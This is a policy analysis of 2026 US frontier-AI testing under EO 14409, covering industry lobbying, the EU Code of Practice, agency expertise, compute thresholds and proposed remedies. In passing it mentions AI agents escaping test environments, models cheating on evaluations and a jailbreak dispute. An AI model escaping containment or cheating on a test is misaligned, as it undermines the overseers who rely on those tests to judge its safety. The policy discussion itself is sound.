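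According to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might later become mandatory. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks called Trump on the morning of the planned signing without other officials knowing. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington.

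This shows that a few well-connected people can stop an executive order, at least for a while, but not that the industry is united. Sacks did not need to take part in any testing programme to reach the president, so his success is weak evidence of what developers gain by taking part.

The companies agree more on narrower questions. Developers with an expensive model ready to sell generally want a short review, strict confidentiality and no licence requirement. They are more likely to disagree about the reported exemption for open models. Meta and Nvidia, both at the August briefing, have released open models. A rule that helps one participant may therefore harm another, and the third premise holds only for some rules.

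### From 90 days to 30

Unnamed sources told Gold and Holmes in May that some of the AI companies preferred a review period of about 14 days. The cut from 90 days to 30 moved the limit about four-fifths of the way to 14. This is the best evidence in the American case that officials gave developers something they wanted.

The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found only one other notable difference between the two texts. Under the draft, the agencies would have consulted the director of NIST, while under the signed order they consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through that director. The change gives a political appointee a formal place in the process, but doesn't obviously help developers.

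The leaked draft that Gizmodo published already contains Section 3(c), the clause against mandatory licensing, in the same words as the order, although Just Security described the clause as missing. Companies may have asked for it earlier, but they can't have won it as a concession between May and June.

In both versions, the government also sets the threshold and the NSA director makes the determination. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the order "a minor win for the tech industry" because of the shorter window. But he said it still contained much that industry had complained about, and that Sacks had "lost the war" when Trump signed practically the same document.

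The drafts don't show who caused the review window to be shortened or why, and an agency with a small staff might have wanted a shorter window whatever the companies preferred. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials who used the full 90 days for each model would have about six under review at once, compared with about two if they used 30 days.

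Comparing two drafts can also miss the most important decision. The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* reports, from unnamed sources, that officials had earlier considered requiring companies to give the government early access, and that some wanted to make testing before release a condition of government contracts. If so, the change from compulsory to voluntary testing happened before the text that leaked in May, and it mattered far more than the 60 days. No public document shows who argued for the change.

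The direction and timing of the change to the 30-day limit make it likely that industry pressure contributed. The public record contains no explanation from the officials who made the change and no dated company memo with matching wording, either of which would be better evidence of influence.

Capture under Carpenter and Moss's test is harder to establish. Some companies asked for a shorter window, which is some evidence for the third condition, but the first two are in dispute. A 90-day window could have given agencies two more months to patch their own systems. It could also have delayed access for the hospitals and banks that were waiting for the model as trusted partners, or discouraged developers from taking part. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, accepted that 90 days was "a real cost in a fast-moving race". Someone who thinks 30 days serves the public better can see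 the cut from 90 days as an improvement.

### What else developers asked for

Developers have also made requests that officials did not grant, or have not visibly granted.

| Request | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A review period of about 14 days | Some AI companies, according to unnamed sources | The limit fell from 90 days to 30 |
| No system that could turn into compulsory review | Sacks, reportedly on behalf of others in industry | Trump cancelled the signing, then signed nearly the same text 12 days later |
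| A transparent legal process for blocking unsafe models | Anthropic, in public | Neither the order nor the reported framework contains one |
| No government choice of a model's customers | Altman, in public | The order still lets officials help select trusted partners |

Anthropic made its request on the day of the export controls, and its cooperation with testing had not protected it from them. This is evidence that the government doesn't simply do what participants want. Industry could still influence the rules, because officials can accept companies' advice in general and still punish a company they distrust.

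Judging whether developers' published requests influenced policy requires careful attention to dates. OpenAI published its action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), on 29 April, about five weeks before Trump signed the order. The plan is about getting AI-powered cyber defence to more people, which is also one aim of Section 2 of the order. But OpenAI wrote that conversations with government experts had informed its plan, so the similarity could mean that officials borrowed from OpenAI, that OpenAI borrowed from officials, or that both responded to Mythos. OpenAI's October 2026 blueprint came out too late to have influenced either the order or the August framework. It can only be compared with later decisions, such as the standards that companies are due to set under the Accord.

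Outsiders can't make this comparison for the classified threshold, because they don't know what developers asked for or what officials chose. The fourth premise is partly true of the order, but there is no public evidence for or against it for the benchmark.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union went through a similar dispute in 2024 and 2025, and many more of the documents are public. Its AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), lawmakers added these models late and left the duties rather vague, and formal standard-setting would have taken too long to fill in the details. The Act therefore provided for a Code of Practice, which companies can follow as a straightforward way to comply. They can also show compliance by other means.

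The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code, and about 1,000 people took part in the consultation. The Commission published the first draft in November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). The experts published further drafts for comment before the final version in July 2025.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, investigated the process with the German group LobbyControl. Its report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, found that companies providing models attended dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitees. Some 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops and, according to sources, never received the promised minutes. In their own meetings,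 these organisations submitted questions in advance through an online platform and voted on which ones the officials should answer. They could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft.

The investigators also saw confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. The second draft had split risks into those that companies had to assess and those they only had to consider. Both companies argued, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged in the optional group. The third draft moved it there. It also weakened the copyright rules, for example by replacing a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with a commitment to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

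The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, rejected the criticism, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with workshops open only to model providers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a fairer defence, describing the process as a possible compromise in which providers got direct access but civil society got a role that the AI Act did not require.

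Campaigners also objected to the consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting. These firms prepared meetings and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised written comments. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and other campaigners planned to take the matter to the European Ombudsman, but no ruling appears to be public. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest.

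This is better evidence of influence than anything in the American case, because the request, its exact wording and the later change are all on record. The AI Act also provides a standard for judging the public interest. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, points out that the Act mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks. But CDT also suggests a different reason for the change, which is that the drafters appear to have read the Act as covering only risks caused directly by a model's most advanced capabilities. Discrimination doesn't need an advanced model, so independent experts could have reached the same result without lobbying.

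Nemitz, a former director at the Commission, and Oueslati argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that companies also had leverage because the Code was voluntary. They claim that leading American companies got exclusive access to the latest text near the end of drafting. In their view, some officials had come to measure the Code's success by how many large companies signed it, so a company could win changes by threatening to stay out. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign, and it refused again in July. When the Commission's Henna Virkkunen presented the final version, she called it "Co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", as quoted by AI Data Analytics Network.

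American agencies have the same problem, since a testing programme would embarrass them if no leading developer joined. Their fallback is also weaker than the Commission's. The Commission can give the Code general validity without the companies' signatures, and the AI Act binds companies that refuse to sign. EO 14409 imposes no duties on developers that stay out, although they may fear other penalties.

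### The case for industry input

Only developers know how often their agents escape from test environments, which safeguards fail and how much computing a fair test needs. A rule written without this knowledge might measure the wrong thing or require something impossible. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, in which respondents valued public comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

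Companies don't always supply such information when officials ask for it. Tran and colleagues used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests and proposals related to AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry overwhelm regulators with technical material.

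That finding doesn't rule out undue influence through the private briefings. Citations are an imperfect measure of expertise, because a developer may describe its own unpublished tests and cite nothing. The study also doesn't cover whether officials acted on the comments. Companies that can get a meeting at the White House may put little effort into a public comment.

Tran and colleagues also cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment to show a court that they considered it. So officials who say they consulted developers haven't necessarily adopted the developers' proposals.

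Officials should be more sceptical when a company claims that a rule is impossible to follow. Nemitz and Oueslati recall that Google first said it could not handle requests to remove personal information under European privacy law, but now processes hundreds of thousands a year. An agency can check such claims against outside research, but that research isn't always independent. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that most academic computer scientists have worked for large technology companies or received money from them. Requiring anyone who advises on a standard to disclose such ties would at least let readers take them into account.

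### Who is left out

A smaller developer that was not at the August briefing has to decide whether to join a programme without having seen its terms. *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that officials told some competitors the rules but not others. The briefed companies do have an advantage, but it is probably smaller than the title suggests, because they reportedly still didn't know how to submit a model or how long a review would take.

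A review also costs a small company relatively more. A start-up with enough cash for six months would use up a sixth of it during a 30-day wait, while a company with billions in revenue would hardly notice. Few start-ups build state-of-the-art closed models, though, so most would not face this choice. For many of them, how officials select trusted partners matters more. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that this selection lets officials favor some companies over others, since a security company without early access may be less prepared for new threats than a competitor that has it.

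Excluded open-weight developers could lose customers who want apparent government approval, but Nolan also reports the view that companies trying to catch up with the leaders could benefit because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. Which effect is stronger depends on whether buyers start to ask for evidence of a government review. No one has measured that, because the framework is too recent and too secret. Reflection AI attended the May briefing, so officials did not exclude every open-weight developer from the start.

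Civil society groups have had the least access. None is reported to have attended either briefing, and the White House is not known to have asked for public comments on the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies can read it. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do this work so that outsiders can question it.

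In Europe, too, campaigners had less access than companies and far fewer staff to follow the process, but they could read the drafts. CDT objected to the draft's treatment of discrimination in March 2025, four months before the Code was final. An American group that wanted to object to the definition of a covered frontier model first learned of it from press leaks in August, after the White House had declared the framework complete.

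## Whether policymakers without technical expertise will set the standards

Officials could get the cyber threshold wrong even if no company influenced them. Officials who can't judge a test may choose a threshold that has little to do with the danger that concerns them, or misinterpret an accurate result. They may also have to rely on someone else to explain the result, often someone from the company that built the model.

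In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, gives an example of a misleading test result. Older tests of an AI agent that books flights check only whether it booked the right one. An agent can pass despite making a serious mistake along the way, which an evaluator would find only by reading every step. An official who saw only the pass rates would not know that anything was missing.

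Critics tend to raise one part of this concern at a time. AP notes that Trump's first two AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were experts in technology investment rather than in evaluating models. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch the NSA's errors. In *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), Steven Tiell of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, writes that Congress, local governments and infrastructure operators will have to act on assessments they can't check.

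### Three decisions behind a threshold

Setting a threshold involves deciding what to measure, whether the measurement is sound, and how much risk to accept. Drink-driving laws show how different people can make these decisions. Legislators chose to measure blood alcohol instead of, say, reaction time. Chemists establish whether a breath-testing device is accurate, which a legislature can't settle by vote, and other researchers estimate how quickly crash risk rises with each drink. Legislators then decide how much extra risk to allow. Utah's limit is 0.05% and the usual limit in other American states is 0.08%, and chemistry can't determine which is right.

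Deciding what to measure in frontier AI is partly political. Someone has to choose whether cyberattacks, biological weapons or discrimination deserve the most attention, and whether to protect rural hospitals or only well-defended networks. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that the administration's focus on national security overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. His argument is about priorities, on which a specialist in exploits has no special authority. But once officials have chosen to protect hospitals from cyberattacks, picking tasks that resemble such attacks takes technical knowledge.

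Judging whether a measurement is sound is almost entirely a technical matter. It involves checking whether each task is solvable, whether the model cheated and whether the evaluators allowed enough computing power. Deciding how much risk to accept is political, because missed dangers and delays harm different people. Officials still need technical staff to estimate both kinds of harm.

People can make one of these decisions while thinking they are making another. An engineer who limits a test to 10 million tokens to save money has in effect decided to ignore well-funded attackers. An official who requires five successes in ten runs may not realise that this rule misses a model with a true success rate of 60% about one time in six. The official doesn't need to calculate that figure, but someone has to provide it, and the official has to know enough to ask where it came from.

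### Who decides what under EO 14409

The White House's text of the order assigns these decisions as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| To test for cyber skill rather than other dangers | The president, in the order itself | Political |
| Which tasks and scoring rules to use | The Treasury, NSA and CISA, after consulting the White House and NIST | Mostly technical |
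| Whether the benchmark is sound | Apparently the same agencies, since the order names no outside reviewer | Technical |
| Where to set the threshold | The NSA director, after consulting White House officials, CISA and others in the Department of War | Political, with technical advice |
| Whether a given model meets it | The NSA director, as the Federation of American Scientists reads the order | Technical |
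| Which trusted partners get early access | The developer and the government together; the order names no agency | Both |

The threshold sets how much risk is acceptable, but no elected official has to approve it. Nor does an independent specialist have to check whether the test's measurements are sound.

### The Treasury

Most criticism of the Treasury's expertise concerns Gold Eagle. Sara Ann Brackett, another contributor to the Atlantic Council collection, called the department's role "puzzling". A week earlier, an inspector general had reported overlapping mandates and insufficient funding at the National Vulnerability Database, the government's public catalogue of known flaws. CISA and NIST had already duplicated each other's work on its entries, and the backlog was at a historic high. Brackett expects that involving another department, without more money for the existing ones, will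 add to the confusion.

Her point about coordination is convincing, but the Treasury doesn't have to analyse the flaws itself. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure go into CISA's existing VINCE platform, according to ExecutiveGov. The Treasury's lack of specialists is more likely to affect its decisions about money and priorities than its handling of a particular flaw. The breach of a Treasury system, which Bracken mentions, is evidence about the department's own defences but doesn't show much about whether its staff can judge a test.

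The Treasury also helps to develop the classified benchmark. Its knowledge of which attacks on banks and payment systems would do the most damage is useful for deciding what to measure, but there is no public evidence that it can judge whether an AI agent's score is reliable. The NSA director makes the final determination and does not have to consult the Treasury, so the order gives little reason to fear that finance officials will set the cyber threshold.

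### The NSA

The NSA has a much better claim to expertise, because its staff find and exploit software flaws for a living. They can probably tell a trivial flaw from a dangerous one better than anyone at CAISI can.

That expertise is narrow, though. It doesn't cover biological weapons, and CISA is better placed to know how fast a rural hospital can install a patch. Testing AI agents is also a separate skill, because evaluators have to choose token budgets and scaffolds and catch models that cheat. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI have published a lot about these problems. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has equally good evaluators.

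The Federation of American Scientists argues that letting the same official set the standard and apply it concentrates authority "with no outside validation". If the benchmark has 100 tasks and a threshold of 60, and a configuration error makes 10 of the tasks impossible, a model that would have solved 65 might solve only 58 or 59 and avoid being designated. The staff who built the benchmark might blame the model for the failures. An outside reviewer who tried the tasks by hand would be more likely to find the error.

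Combining the two roles isn't unusual. The Federal Aviation Administration writes the safety rules for aircraft and also certifies that each design meets them. But it normally publishes proposed rules for comment, and a manufacturer can challenge its decisions in court. EO 14409 provides for neither check, which is the main reason the combination is risky.

The NSA also has a reason to designate too many models. Designation lets a developer give the government early access to a model, and Jen Roberts, also of the Atlantic Council, expects that systematically mapping models' offensive capabilities will give the United States an intelligence advantage. A bias toward designating too many models would do little harm as long as designation carries no penalty.

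### CAISI's money and independence

CAISI has more public experience testing frontier models than any other American agency, but it has had trouble keeping a director. It hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been serving as acting director, according to AP.

CAISI's budget of $10 million a year limits what it can test. At the UK AI Security Institute's price of about $85 for a long run, 40 runs on each of 50 long tasks would cost $170,000 per model. If developers released 24 models a year, the pace before EO 14409 (six in three months), testing them this way would cost about $4.1 million, or two-fifths of CAISI's budget, before staff costs. Developers could provide the computing for free, but CAISI would then depend on them for its tests as well as for the models.

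A draft bill in June would have authorised a tenfold increase in CAISI's funding, to $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a later law. The draft would also have given CAISI a basis in law, which it lacks because the executive branch set it up. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a separate bill on the centre in June. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, so at least one company it tests seems to want it strengthened.

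More money wouldn't settle who controls CAISI. In October, The Information reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They were to report to Michael Kratsios, the science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The same report described CAISI as having a role in the administration's testing framework, though EO 14409 doesn't mention it.

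In November, AP described informal reporting to the White House. Critics of this arrangement fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports, which makes the critics' fear harder for outsiders to dismiss.

### The Super Intelligence Force

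The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, has made the question of expertise more prominent. The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) describes its head, Jay Clayton, as a longtime Wall Street lawyer with no background in the tech industry. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and later led the federal prosecutors in Manhattan.

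KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists the other members:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering

Two of the four have worked with technology companies, Kupor as a partner at a venture capital firm and Michael as an executive at Uber. None of the four is known for testing AI models. Geller (2026) points out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA is absent, although it helps to build the benchmark under EO 14409.

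The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The Force will also review how the government learns of breaches and other AI incidents. It answers to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

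The Force's published remit doesn't let it set the cyber threshold. Clayton still has some influence over the threshold because, as director of national intelligence, he heads the group of agencies that includes the NSA. The NSA director reports to the Secretary of War, however, so Clayton can press for a higher or lower threshold but probably can't order one.

Clayton's background is more useful for the White House Accord. Publicly traded American companies must keep internal financial controls, hire an outside auditor and have a committee of independent directors oversee the audit. The Accord asks much the same of AI companies, and Clayton oversaw the original system as head of the SEC. But financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules that took decades to develop. AI auditors have no such rules, and writing them requires technical knowledge that the Force's members lack.

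Kupor seems aware that the government needs its own way to check companies' work. In a CNBC interview on 12 October, he suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He added that the government wouldn't "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". Verifying an audit takes staff with the skills to conduct one, and CAISI is the obvious place to find them.

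The people the Force listens to may matter more than its members' careers. Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still advise Trump on AI, according to The Korea Times. Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs. Huang knows a great deal about AI hardware, but his company earns more when developers train and run larger models. Officials who can't check such advice have to guess how much the adviser's interests have shaped it.

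### The compute threshold of 2023

Technical advice doesn't guarantee a lasting threshold. In October 2023, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing very large AI models. Until the department defined better conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

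Training compute was an attractive measure because developers could calculate it before training began, without testing the finished model. It was also a reasonable guide to capability, because researchers had found that language models' errors in predicting text fell in a regular pattern as training compute increased. The threshold of 10^26 operations excluded small companies because that much computing was expensive. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip at the time, can do at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. No publicly known model had passed the threshold when Biden signed the order.

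Improved training methods soon weakened the link between compute and capability. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, the requirement would halve 4.5 times in three years, and a developer in October 2026 would need only about

10^26 ÷ 2^4.5 ≈ 4.4 × 10^24 operations

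to match a model that took 10^26 in October 2023. The estimate is uncertain. With the ends of the researchers' range, 5 and 14 months, the answer is anywhere from about 7 × 10^23 to 1.7 × 10^25, but even the highest figure is well under the threshold.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a real example. A common approximation for the operations needed to train a language model is

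C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold. The company also reported performance comparable to that of leading closed models. That comparison came from its own tests, but the model's wide use suggests the claim wasn't far off.

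Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it use more computing on each task. The AI Security Institute gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% to 30% with a larger token budget and no change in training compute. A risk measure based on training operations would rate the model the same in both cases. Distillation causes a similar problem because the count for the distilled model may leave out the computing used to train the original.

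Blaming all this on technical ignorance would be unfair. The drafters presented the number as provisional and told Commerce to update the conditions regularly. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defended such thresholds as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection, as long as officials didn't use them alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. The number still catches models built with the most computing, but it misses later ones that reach the same capability with less.

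The number has outlasted Biden's order. California's 2025 law uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, though it also counts computing from later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 as the threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Two governments with access to expert advice chose thresholds that differ by a factor of ten, partly because the science didn't determine how cautious to be.

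EO 14409 calls for a benchmark that measures cyber skill directly, which is one improvement over a compute threshold. But a test can become too easy or stop resembling real attacks, so someone with the knowledge and authority to revise it has to keep doing so. The order tells agencies to "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it, but outsiders won't be able to see whether they do.

### Why experts should not decide alone

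Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such powerful institutions. One objection is that technical experts aren't neutral. Many have worked for AI companies or hope to, while others have built careers on warning about AI and may be slow to accept evidence that a danger is small. They also disagree among themselves, as the dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak showed. If an engineer chooses the wrong threshold, voters can't remove the engineer, though they can punish the president who appointed the engineer's boss.

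This is a good reason to let politicians decide how much risk is acceptable. Clayton's statement that "the risk of not being first is high", quoted in The Korea Times, is the kind of judgement political leaders are supposed to make, and Americans who think he is too relaxed about safety can vote accordingly. But the same reason doesn't justify letting politicians judge the tests, since voters can't determine through an election whether a task was impossible to solve.

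Voters can't hold a president accountable for a threshold they have never seen. Congress's intelligence committees can question the NSA in private, but this is a real check only if their members or staff can judge the answers. Classifying the threshold therefore weakens accountability, which is the main argument for giving politicians control over it.

Semafor defends the secrecy partly by arguing that there isn't much to hide yet, and that critics are wrong to think officials are withholding a finished standard. It compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and scientific progress, and says that the private sector knows far more about AI safety than the government does.

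That may well be accurate, but it makes the worry about expertise more serious, because if officials are still learning how to test models, they are more likely to make mistakes and have more to gain from outside criticism. Aviation became safer partly because investigators published the causes of crashes and other manufacturers could learn from them. Officials could accept Semafor's head-start argument for keeping results private and still use independent reviewers with security clearances.

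### Remedies and what they cost

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to name federally funded research centres as outside assessors. It suggests four with AI and cybersecurity experience: a MITRE centre for national security engineering, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and the Software Engineering Institute, which already works on Gold Eagle. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. Government officials would still make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, under which outside assessors check the security of cloud services and federal agencies decide whether to use them.

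This would address errors like the ten impossible tasks without making the benchmark public. A two-week check of every model would use up nearly half of the 30-day window, so assessors would do better to review the benchmark before models arrive and then check only a few results. The centres are independent of AI companies but not of the Pentagon, which weakens the proposal. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre, which would make that centre an awkward choice to check the NSA's work.

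The federation wants function-based criteria for trusted partners, which NIST could write and publish after consulting the NSA and CISA. A criterion might, for example, admit any operator of a regional power grid that can keep the model secure and act on the flaws it finds. Publishing the criteria would cost little and make favouritism easier to spot. They could be too rigid if an unusual organisation needed access quickly in an emergency, and they would not improve the threshold.

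The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would take some of the checking away from both the NSA and the developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with a few colleagues from both parties. Some policymakers do have technical training, including Obernolte, a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), developers' duties would vary with their size and include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports.

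Trahan has called for a civilian agency to take on this kind of work, but published summaries of the bill don't describe a new agency. Private verification organisations would inspect developers. In the June draft, the Commerce Department would have overseen these organisations, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model, says the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. The bill doesn't write one testing method into law, so verifiers could update their tests as models change.

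AP notes that an AI company can currently limit an outside evaluator's access or stop working with the evaluator. A legal duty to submit to verification would prevent that. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers might compete for customers by being lenient. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the mortgage securities the banks had created. The power to revoke licences would help only if the Commerce Department could recognise poor work, so the government would still need its own experts.

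The bill has made little progress. In September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The June draft would also have blocked for three years any state laws on how companies build AI models, and this provision drew the most opposition. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *Politico* reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would probably have to start again under the new Democratic majorities.

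Consensus standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) bring together specialists from companies, governments and universities, who circulate drafts, answer comments and vote. This exposes a method to many more critics than a classified process can, and federal law already requires agencies to use such standards where practical. But an ISO standard typically takes about three years, and companies often fill many of the seats because they can afford to send employees. By July 2026 four closed models had finished a simulated network attack that no model could complete before April, so a threshold written this way would be out of date by the time it was published. Rules about reporting token budgets, numbers of runs and margins of error would last much longer.

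| Remedy | What it would improve | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessors | The soundness of the classified benchmark | Extra time, and assessors who depend on Pentagon funding |
| Published partner criteria | Fairness in who gets early access | Less flexibility; no effect on the threshold |
| A larger CAISI with a basis in law | The government's own staff and computing | About $90 million more a year; political control could remain |
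| FRONTIER Act verification | Outside access that developers can't withdraw | Possible leniency, and a need for expert supervision |
| Consensus standards | Shared, public methods of measurement | Slow work and heavy company participation |

Under any of these remedies, politicians would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act's public standard is, in Fathom's words, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and people can disagree about what is adequate. Congress could make the choice easier to question by requiring the NSA director to report, in a closed session if necessary, how often the chosen threshold is likely to miss dangerous models and designate harmless ones. Members wouldn't need to understand how the benchmark works to ask why the director accepted those error rates, and independent assessors could tell them whether the rates were accurate.
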